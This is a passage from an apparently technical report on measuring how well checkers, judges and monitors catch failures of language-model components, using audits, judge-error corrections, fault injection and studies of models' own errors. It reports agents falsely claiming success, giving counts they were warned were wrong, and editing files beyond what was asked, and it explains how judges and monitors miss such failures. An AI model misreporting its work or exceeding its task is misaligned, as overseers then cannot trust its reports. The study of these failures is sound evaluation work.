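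Small checks of a judge therefore provide little information about its coverage. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* used ten runs to check each of its judges, and one judge had an estimated recall (another word for coverage) of 100%. Even if all ten runs had been true cases, a perfect score would show only that recall was above 74%, at 95% confidence. The paper acknowledges that its check can detect a badly miscalibrated judge but cannot tightly bound the error rate.

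Reviewing every flagged output does not help much when failures are rare. Suppose a million requests produce 1,000 failures, and the checker catches 950 of them but also flags 1% of the correct outputs. To show 90% coverage after reviewing everything flagged, the evaluator still has to audit about 28,000 passed outputs and find no errors. That is only slightly fewer than the 29,000 in the table.

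Stratified sampling can reduce the number of audits needed. The evaluator divides the passed outputs into groups, audits the riskier groups more heavily, and weights each error by the number of outputs it represents. For a fixed number of audits, Neyman allocation gives the most precise estimate of total errors. It makes the number of audits in each group proportional to the group's size times √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of the group's outputs that are errors.

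Suppose 890 of the shop's passed decisions involve partial refunds and contain 100 of the 150 missed errors. The rule assigns about 310 of the 1,000 audits to these decisions and 690 to the other 8,000. Each error found among the partial refunds then represents about three missed errors, and each error found elsewhere represents about twelve. The resulting estimate is as precise as one from a simple random audit of about 1,600 decisions.

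To get this gain, the shop needs a rough estimate of p in each group, which it can get from a small pilot audit. For the breast cancer program, Tang and colleagues found that even a perfect allocation would have reduced the variance by less than 20%, and the allocations they estimated from pilots did not consistently beat simple random sampling.

A pilot can also show which kind of mistake to look for. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) audited records labelled by an AI model and first found 62 misses and 8 false positives among 350 records, so its next round targeted unflagged records. After a new rule reduced the misses to 28, the next round covered both flagged and unflagged records. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, similarly recommends collecting more human ratings for the kinds of output where a model's ratings are poor predictors of human ratings.

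### Correcting for an imperfect judge

A language model can label all 8,890 passed decisions for less than the cost of a human audit. The label it gives is often wrong, but if its error rates are known, they can be corrected for. Call this model the judge, to distinguish it from the checker whose coverage the shop wants to measure, and define:

- e: the true share of outputs that are wrong
- r: the share of outputs that the judge rejects
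- Se (sensitivity): the probability that the judge rejects a wrong output
- Sp (specificity): the probability that the judge accepts a correct output

The judge's rejections consist of wrong outputs that it recognises and correct outputs that it rejects by mistake:

r = e × Se + (1 − e) × (1 − Sp)

Solving for e gives

e = (r + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. The denominator is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

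Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Among the passed decisions it rejects 135 of the 150 wrong ones and 437 of the 8,740 correct ones, so r is 572 / 8,890, or 6.43%. The correction gives e = (0.0643 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 1.7%, which matches the true rate of 150 missed errors in 8,890 passed decisions.

But the correction is very sensitive to errors in the estimate of the judge's specificity. If the shop believed the specificity was 94%, it would estimate 46 missed errors and a DC of 88%. At 96%, it would estimate 252 missed errors and a DC of 58%. People would have to label about 1,800 correct decisions to measure the specificity to within one percentage point, more than the 1,000 in the direct audit.

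The same equation can also give a threshold for the judge's raw rejection rate, as in *Noisy but Valid* (2026). To test whether fewer than 2% of the passed decisions are wrong, the shop would compare that rate with 5% + 0.85 × 2%, or 6.7%, and allow for sampling error.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, provide a confidence interval based on the variance

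[r(1 − r)/n + e² × Se(1 − Se)/mw + (1 − e)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/mc] / J²

Here n is the number of outputs that the judge labels alone, and mw and mc are the numbers of wrong and correct outputs that people have also labelled. Running the judge on more outputs reduces only the first term. When errors are rare, the third term dominates, so most of the human labels should go to correct outputs. Lee and colleagues use a small pilot to choose how to split the labels. In their simulations, the interval contained the true value about 95% of the time, while an interval around the uncorrected figure almost never did.

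They also worked out when a corrected judge gives a better estimate than the same human labels used directly. If half of the outputs are wrong and the judge can label unlimited outputs, it needs to be right about 85% of the time on both wrong and correct outputs. By the same formula, the shop's judge would need to be right more than 98% of the time, because only 1.7% of the passed decisions are wrong. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another comparison benchmark.

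Other estimators use the human labels more efficiently. Prediction-powered inference takes the judge's average over all outputs and subtracts the average difference between judge and human on the outputs that both labelled. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this estimate has lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. A tuned version, which gives less weight to a poor judge, does at least as well as either.

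For a judge like the shop's, with 1,000 human labels and a very large number of judged outputs, the Rogan–Gladen correction is about as precise as 250 human labels used alone, based on the variance formulas. Plain prediction-powered inference is equivalent to about 340 labels, and the tuned version to about 1,250. Only the tuned version makes the judge worth using, because the other two methods are less precise than the 1,000 human labels alone.

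### When the correction misleads

The Rogan–Gladen correction has one advantage over the more efficient methods. Lee and colleagues show that it remains valid when the share of wrong outputs differs between the human-labelled sample and the outputs being evaluated, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both.

This condition is unlikely to hold for coverage estimates. The shop's easiest source of human labels is the 810 flagged decisions, but it wants to count the errors that the checker missed. Suppose the judge recognises 90% of flagged errors but only 40% of missed ones. It then rejects 497 passed decisions, the corrected count of missed errors is 62 instead of 150, and the estimated DC is 85%.

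Ameur and colleagues derive the exact size of this bias. If Se and Sp are the assumed rates and Se′ and Sp′ are the true rates for the outputs in question, the corrected estimate of e is too high by

[e × (Se′ − Se) + (1 − e) × (Sp − Sp′)] / J

A small J magnifies any mismatch, and the mismatch can be large. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of web-agent runs with expert labels, in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of runs but only 18% to 48% among the longest. Length may not be the cause, but a shared correction would still be wrong for an agent whose runs are longer. In their simulation of four agents, a shared correction never ranked the agents correctly in 250 trials, even with perfectly measured average error rates. Random human audits kept the average bias for every agent below 0.3 percentage points.

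Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case where the correction made the estimate less accurate. On a set of biology questions, the model Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. Two judges were much worse at marking Gemma's answers (J of 0.09 and 0.18) than Qwen's (0.38 and 0.53). Their uncorrected verdicts put Gemma about 12 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind with one judge and 22 with the other, and neither confidence interval included the true difference.

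Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but with one judge the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points. Tuned prediction-powered inference got the direction of the difference right but overestimated its size by a factor of about three. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J with confidence intervals for each model, and making weaker claims when J is low. Kim and colleagues also advise measuring the error rates of each model-judge pair against ground truth.

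### Estimates without a gold standard

Some methods use no human labels and infer the truth from how several imperfect raters agree. The best known are latent-class models, which Dawid and Skene used in 1979 to estimate raters' error rates. In these models, each output belongs to a hidden class, right or wrong, and each rater has its own sensitivity and specificity.

Two raters' verdicts are not enough to estimate both the share of wrong outputs and each rater's two error rates. These are five unknowns, and the frequencies of the four possible verdict combinations provide only three independent numbers. Three raters provide seven independent numbers for seven unknowns. The equations then have a single solution if the raters are better than chance and their errors are independent given whether the output is actually wrong.

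Errors that the judges share make the estimate wrong, and the data don't show it. Suppose three judges each independently reject 90% of half of the shop's 150 missed errors, but treat the other half exactly as they treat correct decisions. The model then fits the verdicts perfectly with 75 missed errors instead of 150, and estimates DC at 82%. It counts the other 75 as correct because their verdicts look no different from those on correct decisions.

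Language-model judges do share errors, as the correlations between leading models showed. In *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) proved that if the errors may depend on one another in any way, the verdicts alone cannot narrow down the true share of wrong outputs, which could be anything from 0 to 100%. Adding models or prompts does not narrow this range, and neither does assuming that wrong outputs tend to get at least as many rejections as correct ones.

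Human labels can narrow the range. Suppose they show that a judge rejects at least 85% of wrong decisions and accepts at least 94% of correct ones. If the judge rejects 6.43% of the passed decisions, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer's bounds put the share of wrong decisions among them between 0.5% and 7.6%. The shop's DC would then be between 34% and 90%.

An intermediate approach models the dependence. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) does this for repeated verdicts by one language model, and needs no human labels if that model accepts right and wrong items at sufficiently different rates. But the estimate then depends more heavily on the statistical model being correct. When Ameur and colleagues simulated three judges, the average error of the label-free estimate rose from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points as the judges' errors became more dependent.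 When humans audited a random 10% of cases, the average error stayed at or below 1 point.

Capture–recapture is a simpler method, which biologists use to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked. For the shop, the 350 errors the checker caught are the marked fish. Suppose a second, independent search finds 300 errors, 210 of which the checker had caught. The estimated total is 350 × 300 / 210 = 500 errors, and DC is 210 / 300, or 70%.

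This DC is the checker's coverage of the errors that the second search finds. If the checker and the second search both find the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones, the estimate is too high. Suppose the second search finds 270 of the 350 caught errors but only 30 of the 150 missed ones. The estimated total is then 389 errors, and the estimated DC is 90%, although the true DC is 70%. To avoid this, the second search must be as likely to find an error that the checker missed as one that it caught. A random audit by a careful reviewer comes closer to this than a second language model does.

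### When experts disagree

So far every decision has been either right or wrong, but experts do not always agree which. For *MemGuard* (2026), two authors independently judged whether the evidence supported an automatic verifier's verdicts on 800 agent runs. They disagreed on 76 (9.5%). The sample deliberately included many uncertain cases, so a random audit would probably produce less disagreement. But only 1.7% of the shop's passed decisions are wrong, so even 2% disagreement could affect the estimate as much as the errors themselves.

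Some disagreements come from mistakes, such as a reviewer overlooking a line in the order record, and discussion or a third reviewer can settle them. Others arise because the rules do not determine the answer. In *Probing agent overeagerness*, a person disagreed with one of the judges on three of ten runs, each time for the same reason. The agent had edited a file when the user had only asked a question, but the edit changed comments or documentation and did not affect how the program behaved. Somebody first had to decide whether such edits counted, and adding reviewers would not have resolved the disagreement.

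Suppose the shop's policy allows refunds for "unused" goods and does not mention opened boxes. Of the 9,200 decisions counted as correct, 100 depend on whether goods in opened boxes are unused, and the checker flagged 10 of them. If the shop counts all 100 as wrong, DC falls from 70% to 360 / 600, or 60%. An auditor cannot determine which figure is right from the current policy. The shop can clarify the policy, report both figures, or tell the component to refer such cases to an employee.

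*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) found that when several ratings may be correct, the way evaluators ask for ratings affects how good a judge appears. A reviewer who has to choose between "right" and "wrong" will pick one even when both are defensible, so the data won't show the disagreement. The shop could add a third option for such cases and calculate DC twice, counting them once as right and once as wrong.

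A narrower definition of error also helps reviewers agree. Two doctors may disagree about whether 3 mg of warfarin is the best dose for a patient, but they can easily agree on whether the medication record matches the discharge letter. If the hospital uses the component only to copy medications from the letter into the record, its reviewers should judge only whether the two match.

Counting disputed decisions as wrong can raise DC, so it is not always the cautious choice. If the checker had flagged 90 of the 100 opened-box decisions instead of 10, DC would have risen to 440 / 600, or 73%. The residual dangerous failure rate would still have risen from 1.5% to 1.6%, because the checker would have let through ten more decisions that might be wrong.

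## Experiments that inject known faults

Estimating diagnostic coverage (DC) from real errors takes a lot of labelling when errors are rare. In fault injection, the experimenter creates the failures and counts how many the checker catches. Because the experimenter knows every fault, and therefore the denominator of DC, nobody has to search for missed errors.

Injection measures what share of failures a checker detects, but not how often failures occur. *Development of a Fault Injection-Based Dependability Assessment Methodology for Digital I&C Systems* (2012), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission on instrumentation and control systems in power plants, treats the idea that injection can supply failure rates as a common misconception. To calculate the residual dangerous failure rate, an engineer needs the component's failure rate from another source, such as an audit.

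### The classical method

Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993), in *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, describe an injection experiment by four sets, known by their initials as FARM:

- F, the faults to inject
- A, the activation, meaning the work the system does during the experiment
- R, the readouts, meaning what the experimenter records
- M, the measures calculated from the readouts, such as coverage

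The activation matters because a fault in a part that the system is not using has no effect. Each experiment combines one fault with one piece of work, ideally drawn at random in the proportions expected in real use. After n experiments, the estimated coverage at time t is

C(t) = N(t) / n

where N(t) is the number of experiments in which the system had responded correctly by time t, for example by raising an alarm. The experimenter has to stop watching at some point and counts any later alarm as a miss, so the estimate of eventual coverage tends to be too low.

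Arlat and colleagues applied the method to Delta-4, a network of computers designed to keep working when one of them fails. They forced signals to zero or one on the pins of 86 chips in one computer's network controller. They ran almost 20,000 experiments of about five minutes each. In a typical series, 93% of the injected faults caused an error. Arlat and colleagues calculated coverage from only those faults, since a fault that causes no error gives the system nothing to detect.

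They then calculated the share of errors that did not disturb the other computers, whether or not the faulty controller had detected them. This share was 85% for an early version and 90% after software corrections, some of them prompted by the experiments. With duplicated controller circuits and newer software, it reached 99.55% (all but 18 of 4,019 errors), with a 95% confidence interval of 99.34% to 99.70%. Even this narrow interval led to a wide range of reliability estimates. Under the more favourable of two sets of assumptions, the network would run 2,000 times as long as a single computer before its first failure, but values within the interval gave anything from 800 to 4,000 times.

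### Weighting the kinds of fault

The result of an injection experiment depends on the work the system is doing. Folkesson and Karlsson, in *Considering Workload Input Variations in Error Coverage Estimation*, flipped single bits in a processor while it sorted seven numbers. They injected 4,000 faults for each of 25 starting orders. The share of faults that led to an undetected wrong result ranged from 7.8% to 13.7%, although the program and its error checks stayed the same.

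Stratified sampling deals with such differences. Powell, Cukier and Arlat (1996), in *On stratified sampling for high coverage estimations*, divide the combinations of fault and activity into classes, or strata. The experimenter injects faults in each class separately and weights the results by how common each class is in use:

DC = Σ pᵢ × (dᵢ / nᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of real failures in class i, nᵢ is the number of failures injected in that class, and dᵢ is the number of those that the checker detects. Suppose the refund shop injects three kinds of wrong decisions, 100 of each.

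| Kind of wrong decision | Share of real errors | Injected | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong amount | 20% | 100 | 95 |
| Wrong item in the order | 30% | 100 | 90 |
| Policy misread | 50% | 100 | 48 |

The checker caught 233 of the 300 injected errors, or 78%. Weighting each error type by its share of real errors gives a stratified estimate of 0.2 × 95% + 0.3 × 90% + 0.5 × 48% = 70%. The 78% figure is too high because the checker caught only 48% of misread policies, which make up half of the real errors but only a third of the injected ones.

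The variance of the estimate is Σ pᵢ² × cᵢ(1 − cᵢ) / nᵢ, where cᵢ is the coverage in class i. In the example this gives a 95% interval of about ±5 percentage points. The shop could narrow it to about ±4 points by using two thirds of its injections on misread policies. But the formula leaves out any error in the weights. If misread policies actually made up 70% of real errors, wrong items 20% and wrong amounts 10%, DC would be 61%, and more injections would not reveal the mistake.

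Hardware engineers can take the weights from failure-rate data, but the shop has to get them by sorting a sample of its real errors into classes, including errors the checker missed. Injection therefore reduces the need for an audit without removing it.

When engineers don't know how likely each fault is, they often treat all faults as equally likely. NRC's report shows that this makes the coverage estimate too low if the checker catches common faults better than rare ones, and too high in the opposite case. Designers usually concentrate on common faults, so the estimate will probably be too low, which is the safe direction. The report offers this as a practical argument and identifies no study that has tested it on real systems.

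The variance formula can also understate uncertainty when coverage is very high. If the checker catches all 100 errors in a class, the formula gives a variance of zero for that class, although its true coverage could be as low as 97%. Powell and colleagues therefore examined when the usual normal approximation fails and derived confidence limits that do not need it. *Coverage estimation methods for stratified fault-injection* (Cukier, Powell and Arlat, 1999) added Bayesian methods, which combine the results with a prior distribution for coverage.

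### Faults in a tool and errors in an output

Two kinds of injection experiment with language models are easy to confuse. In a tool-fault experiment, the order database might return a price of $80 for an item that cost $60, and the experimenter records whether the refund component reports a problem. In an output-fault experiment, the component correctly outputs a refund of $60, and the experimenter changes it to $80 and records whether the checker detects the error.

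| | Tool-fault experiment | Output-fault experiment |
|---|---|---|
| What the experimenter changes | A result that a tool returns | The component's own output |
| What should detect the change | The language model | The checker |
| What the detection rate measures | The model's coverage of its tools' failures | The checker's coverage of the component's failures |

Only an output-fault experiment measures diagnostic coverage for the component's own failures. A model that spots nearly every bad database result may still misread the refund policy, and its checker may miss the mistake. Tool-fault experiments are useful for a safety analysis because the component can make a wrong decision when the model accepts a tool's error.

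### Kraishan's experiment with faulty tools

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) reports a tool-fault experiment with six models, a reasoning model (which works through a problem before answering) and an ordinary counterpart from each of the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. The models worked as agents on 24 multi-step tasks from an existing benchmark that simulates services such as travel booking, share trading and a file system. Each model attempted each task twice under each of five conditions, for a total of 1,440 trials. Another 480 trials tested a prompt change on the two Claude models, bringing the total to 1,920.

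Each faulty trial contained one fault, and later calls to the tools worked normally. Kraishan excluded trials in which the agent never called the affected tool, so the analysis covers 1,694 trials.

| Condition | What the tool returned | Trials | Agent treated the result as a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Error message | 379 | 91.6% |
| Missing tool | Error message | 273 | 91.2% |
| Renamed parameter | Error message | 284 | 91.2% |
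| Plausible wrong value | For example, a number off by 20% to 60%, or a list with an item missing | 374 | 58.8% |
| No fault | Successful result | 306 | 26.8% |

Agents treated explicit errors as a problem in 91.3% of trials overall (95% interval 88% to 94%). They treated plausible wrong values as a problem in 58.8% of trials (95% interval 46% to 71%). The second interval is wider partly because the experiment reused the same 24 tasks throughout.

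The clean runs change how one should read the 58.8%. Agents also reported a problem after 26.8% of successful results, so some of their reports in the wrong-value trials probably had nothing to do with the wrong value. Suppose such unrelated reports are equally common in both conditions and independent of whether the agent notices the fault. The share d of wrong values that agents really noticed then satisfies

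0.588 = d + (1 − d) × 0.268

which gives d = 44%. The same correction lowers the figure for explicit errors only slightly, from 91% to 88%. The agents' reports would also make poor alarms. If 5% of tool results were wrong in this way, only about one report in ten would follow a wrong result.

Kraishan used another language model to judge whether an agent had treated a result as a problem. The judge received one tool call, the result, and what the agent wrote next. Its input did not state which condition a trial belonged to, though it included any error message. In clean runs, the judge assessed a call from the middle of the run.

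Kraishan also coded 100 random trials by hand without seeing the judge's labels. The original scheme had three categories: no reaction, acknowledging the problem, and noticing something odd but explaining it away. Agreement with the judge was poor, with a kappa of 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Merging the categories into a yes-or-no question raised kappa to 0.69, with agreement on 86% of the 92 trials that both had coded. This level of agreement is adequate for a gap of 32 points between explicit errors and wrong values, but not for small differences. The method also counts an agent as missing a fault if it noticed the fault but wrote nothing about it.

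Reasoning models treated faults as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Only the Qwen pair showed a clear difference on both measures. Adding a prompt instruction to check every tool result had almost no effect on the detection of wrong values (from 60.6% to 59.6%).

Kraishan also measured how often agents recovered, meaning that the simulated services ended in the same state as in a fault-free run by the same model. Even two fault-free runs matched only 63% of the time. The recovery rate was 60% after a wrong value and 40% when a tool was missing. The 60% may overstate how well agents handled wrong values, because an agent can leave every record correct and still tell the user a wrong number.

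### Silent API failures and what agents do with a warning

An agent that notices a fault may still use the faulty result. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) separated noticing a fault from acting on it. An API, an interface through which one program requests data from another, fails silently when it reports success but returns something other than what the program requested.

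Dip and colleagues sent slightly wrong requests to 15 public research APIs, and 11 of them silently mishandled at least one. When a request to the chemistry database ChEMBL misnamed a filter, the API ignored the filter and returned a count of 2,921,148 instead of 4,225.

For the main experiment they built their own catalogue of 400 records and asked agents how many records met two or three conditions. They injected six types of fault into the catalogue's API:

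- ignoring the last filter
- reporting at most five matches
- treating "and" as "or"
- ignoring any filter on a certain field
- ignoring "not"
- adding one to the count

The fault recurred on every call, so repeating a request did not help. The agent received only the count and could not inspect the records.

A wrong count may not be recognisable on its own, but extra requests can expose it. Suppose the catalogue holds 200 tumour samples, of which 120 passed quality control. The number that passed and the number that did not should add up to 200. If the API ignores the quality filter, it returns 200 for both, and the total of 400 reveals the fault. The harness, the software that runs the agent's tool calls, can make this check without a language model.

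The table shows the average results for seven open-weight models.

| Protection | Wrong answers with a fault | Correct answers without a fault |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 84.9% |
| Permission to abstain, no check | 73.3% | 86.1% |
| Check with a warning to the agent | 70.1% | 86.3% |
| Check with a warning and permission to abstain | 18.2% | 83.5% |
| Check, with the harness withholding failed counts | 1.7% | 84.9% |

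Agents did respond to the warnings in what they wrote, but they usually gave the number anyway. Their stated confidence fell from 1.00 on clean runs to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. Telling agents they could answer "cannot be determined" greatly reduced wrong answers on average, but the rate still ranged from 0% to 59% depending on the model. When the harness withheld the count, no model gave wrong answers more than 4% of the time.

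The problem persisted in newer models. Without protection, GPT-5.6 Sol gave wrong answers in 89% of faulty runs. A warning reduced this to 11%, but the related models Terra and Luna gave wrong answers in 54% and 63% of runs even with a warning. Withholding the count kept wrong answers to at most 1.4% of runs for each of the three models.

These results show why an alarm alone should not count towards DC. A language-model judge that saw the results of the check flagged 82% of the faulty runs, but the agents reported the flagged count in 77% of those runs. Most of those detections would not count under the hardware rule, which requires a detected failure to lead to a safe state or a timely repair.

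Withholding the count makes the system safer by making it abstain. With a fault present, 96% of runs ended without a number, and correct answers fell from 16% to 2%. Abstaining is a safe failure only if someone can get the count another way or do without it.

### Errors inserted into a model's output

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) ran an early output-fault experiment at OpenAI. They trained a model called CriticGPT to review code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each one, so raters knew which bug to look for when they judged whether a review had found it.

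Both CriticGPT and ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, who spent about 50 minutes on a typical example. McAleese and colleagues also tested natural errors, which contractors had already spotted in ChatGPT's ordinary work. Raters preferred the model-written reviews to human ones more than 80% of the time for inserted bugs, but 63% of the time for natural errors. These percentages measure preferences rather than detection rates, but they show that a checker's apparent advantage over people can depend on where the errors came from.

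The inserted bugs were harder for people to find than the natural errors, and more severe on average. This was partly deliberate, because McAleese and colleagues asked the contractors to confirm that a model reviewer missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, though they did not strictly enforce this. The natural errors, by contrast, included only those a person had already found, so neither set was a random sample of ChatGPT's errors.

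To see how much such selection can matter, suppose half of a model's bugs are obvious and half are subtle, and a checker catches 95% of the obvious ones and 50% of the subtle ones on any attempt. Its true coverage is 72.5%.

| Bugs in the test | Measured coverage |
|---|---|
| All bugs | 72.5% |
| Bugs that the checker missed at least once in three earlier attempts | 56% |
| Bugs that a person had found, if people find 80% of obvious and 20% of subtle bugs | 86% |

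Automatic bug generators raise the same issue. *Challenging Bug Prediction and Repair Models with Synthetic Bugs* (2023) compares several of them, including LEAM, which learns from real bugs how to alter code, and the paper's own BugFarm, which is designed to produce bugs that are hard to detect. According to the paper, raising one of BugFarm's settings makes the bugs more complex, so the experimenter partly chooses how hard the test will be. The experiments use only altered programs that fail a software test, which confirms that each bug is real but excludes errors that the tests do not exercise.

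### Whether injected faults resemble real ones

The main objection to injection is that a checker may catch injected errors more or less often than real ones. The hospital component shows how an injected error can be too easy to catch. Suppose the component correctly records the new warfarin dose of 3 mg and adds that the doctor has reduced the dose. If an experimenter changes only the number to 5 mg, a checker that also sees the previous dose of 5 mg can tell that the dose was not reduced. In the real error, the component wrote 5 mg and said the treatment was unchanged, so the record was consistent. Injected errors can also fall too often on easy demands, as with the tester who planted one error in every letter.

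The designers may also have built the checker with the injected faults in mind. Dip and colleagues tested for this by writing six new types of API fault after they had finished their method. On the original six types, withholding counts that failed the check had reduced wrong answers by 98%. On the new types, in a test of the harness without a language model, it reduced them by 60%, from 132 to 53 in 216 tasks. The harness also withheld 43 of the 84 counts that were correct despite the fault. For one of the new types, all 36 counts were correct, so treating every injected fault as a failure would give the wrong denominator for diagnostic coverage.

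An experiment is more representative when its injected faults are based on real ones, but someone has to collect those first. Dip and colleagues had observed only one of the six original fault types, the ignored last filter, in real APIs. According to the NRC's report, engineers have no agreed model of software faults for safety-critical systems, although injecting such faults is technically easy. A company with a language-model component can build its own list of faults from audited errors, weight them by their observed proportions, and update the list and weights when it changes the model.

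Another approach is to make the component produce the errors itself. The refund shop could hide one clause of its policy from the component but show the full policy to the checker. The component would then write a fluent, consistent decision based on incomplete information, and the shop would know the right answer from the full policy. Some decisions would still be correct, and others would be wrong in unexpected ways, so the shop would have to sort them afterwards. Similarly, in *An Approach to Experimentally Obtain Service Dependability Characteristics of the Jgroup/ARM system*, Helvik, Meling and Montresor injected up to three server crashes per run at random times and only later grouped the runs by how many crashes had overlapped.

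Errors generated by a weaker model would be less suitable, because Zhou and colleagues found that such errors were easier to catch.

It also helps to test whether injected errors are recognisable as injected. McAleese and colleagues trained models to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models struggled, but larger ones did better. If a classifier can easily separate injected errors from natural ones, a checker may be responding to traces of the editing. If the classifier can't, that is weaker evidence that injected errors can stand in for natural ones, because the two kinds may still differ in how hard they are to catch.

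The most direct test compares the checker's coverage of injected and natural errors of the same kind. Suppose it catches 90% of injected policy errors but only 20 of 40 natural ones found in a random audit of all decisions. The 95% interval for its coverage of natural errors is 34% to 66%, so the injected errors are clearly too easy. If the audit had found only ten natural errors and the checker had caught seven, the interval would be 35% to 93%. That range includes 90%, so the shop could not tell whether the injected errors were too easy.

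Low coverage in an injection experiment is often easier to interpret than high coverage. One of the new faults in Dip and colleagues' test made the API match word stems instead of exact words. It produced 32 wrong counts, and the check missed all of them. A different mix of faults would change the overall coverage figure, but the check would still miss this kind of fault.

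## Tests on labelled errors that models make themselves

Injecting errors doesn't show whether a checker catches real errors as often as planted ones. To find out, researchers run the component without planting errors and compare the checker's alarms with independent reference labels. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that neither planted errors nor another model's errors can stand in for the component's own. Results from *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of how well language models spot fake references, are consistent with this argument. The three models tested caught 92% to 100% of fakes designed to fool them, but only 66% to 73% of those generated by a language model.

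### Failures that announce themselves

Some failures are apparent without a checker, because the component crashes, times out, returns nothing or reports that it could not do the task. The share of failures that are apparent in this way is the system's coverage before anyone adds a checker. Strictly, this share is closer to safe failure fraction (SFF) than to diagnostic coverage (DC), since a failure that the component reports is safe if somebody takes over the task.

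Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that about 75% of failures were silent in *MAESTRO*, a test suite for systems in which several language-model agents work together. The output was incomplete or too vague in 48% of failures and contained a wrong fact in 28%. Another 16% were empty answers, and only 8% were crashes or timeouts.

GPT-4o-mini assigned these labels, and the distinction between silent and announced failures is not always clear. When one system replied that its tools could not answer the question, one judge model classed the reply as an empty answer and another classed it as a wrong fact. The mix of failures also depended on the model inside the system. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite often returned nothing when uncertain, while GPT-4o-mini tended to give complete but wrong answers.

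An even smaller share of coding agents' failures is visible, with one exception. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, ran each of four models five times on each of 50 real bugs from Python projects. The reference label was whether the submitted patch passed the project's tests. A run that ended without a patch was a visible failure, so the visible share of failures is (1 − submission rate) / (1 − success rate).

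| Model | Bug fixed | No patch | Wrong patch | Announced share of failures | Tasks with five wrong patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65% | 3% | 32% | 9% | 7 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 30% | 20% | 61% | 4 of 50 |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 0% | 56% | 0% | 19 of 50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18% | 1% | 81% | 1% | 33 of 50 |

Gemini fixed more bugs than GPT-5 and submitted about a third as many wrong patches, but ranking the agents only by how often they submit a patch would put GPT-5 first and Gemini last.

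The last column counts tasks on which the model submitted a patch in all five runs and every patch failed. These tasks account for 68% of GPT-5's failed runs and 80% of Llama 4's. The five patches usually differed in wording but were based on a similar idea. In one case the correct fix was to delete a four-line conversion, but Claude kept the conversion in all five runs and added a warning that it would change in future. GPT-5 misread the task in the same way. Mehta used patches for unrelated bugs as the baseline, which somewhat exaggerates the similarity because any two patches for the same bug have something in common.

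A checker that reruns the agent and looks for disagreement will flag little in such cases. Prompting did not help much either. GPT-5's success rate rose from 44% to 46% when Mehta told it to explain the bug before editing, and stayed at 44% when the instruction was to write a failing test first.

The agents were also poor at recognising when to do nothing. In a further test on ten of the tasks, Mehta fixed the bug in advance and gave the agents the original bug report. All four models edited code that was already correct in most runs.

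### False success

An agent that wrongly claims to have finished a task is harder to catch than one that stops. Advani (2026) calls this kind of claim "false success" and measures it on two benchmarks in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*.

The first, tau2-bench, simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. It compares the final state of the database with the state the task required. Of 9,876 runs by eight models, 1,730 failed. Advani sorted the failures by searching the agent's last message for phrases such as "has been processed" or "I'm unable to". Human labels agreed with this sorting in 91.5% of a sample of 200.

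| Last message in a failed run | Runs | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claims success | 616 | 36% |
| Admits failure or hands over | 753 | 44% |
| Unclear | 361 | 21% |

The announced share is therefore between 44% and 64%, depending on how one counts the unclear messages. Per demand, at least 6.2% of all runs ended in a false success.

False successes made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, with the other models in between. The Qwen model reasons at length before it answers, but it tended to explain why the action should have worked without checking whether it had. False successes made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the shop tasks, but only 3% in the telecoms tasks. In the telecoms tasks, the simulated customer can also inspect and change the system, which may expose false claims. Other explanations are possible, because this is the only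 domain of that kind and it had only 15 false successes.

The second benchmark, AppWorld, has coding agents operate simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping. Some agents end a task by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, so nobody has to interpret their wording. Of 1,879 failed runs that ended with such a report, 1,425 (76%) reported success. Including runs that stopped without a report would lower that percentage, and including two agent designs that always report success would raise it. The AppWorld agents also used much older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.

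### Why judges believed the agents

Advani then tested whether five language models could distinguish false successes from true ones on tau2-bench, and measured this by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen error a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correct run, so guessing scores 0.5.

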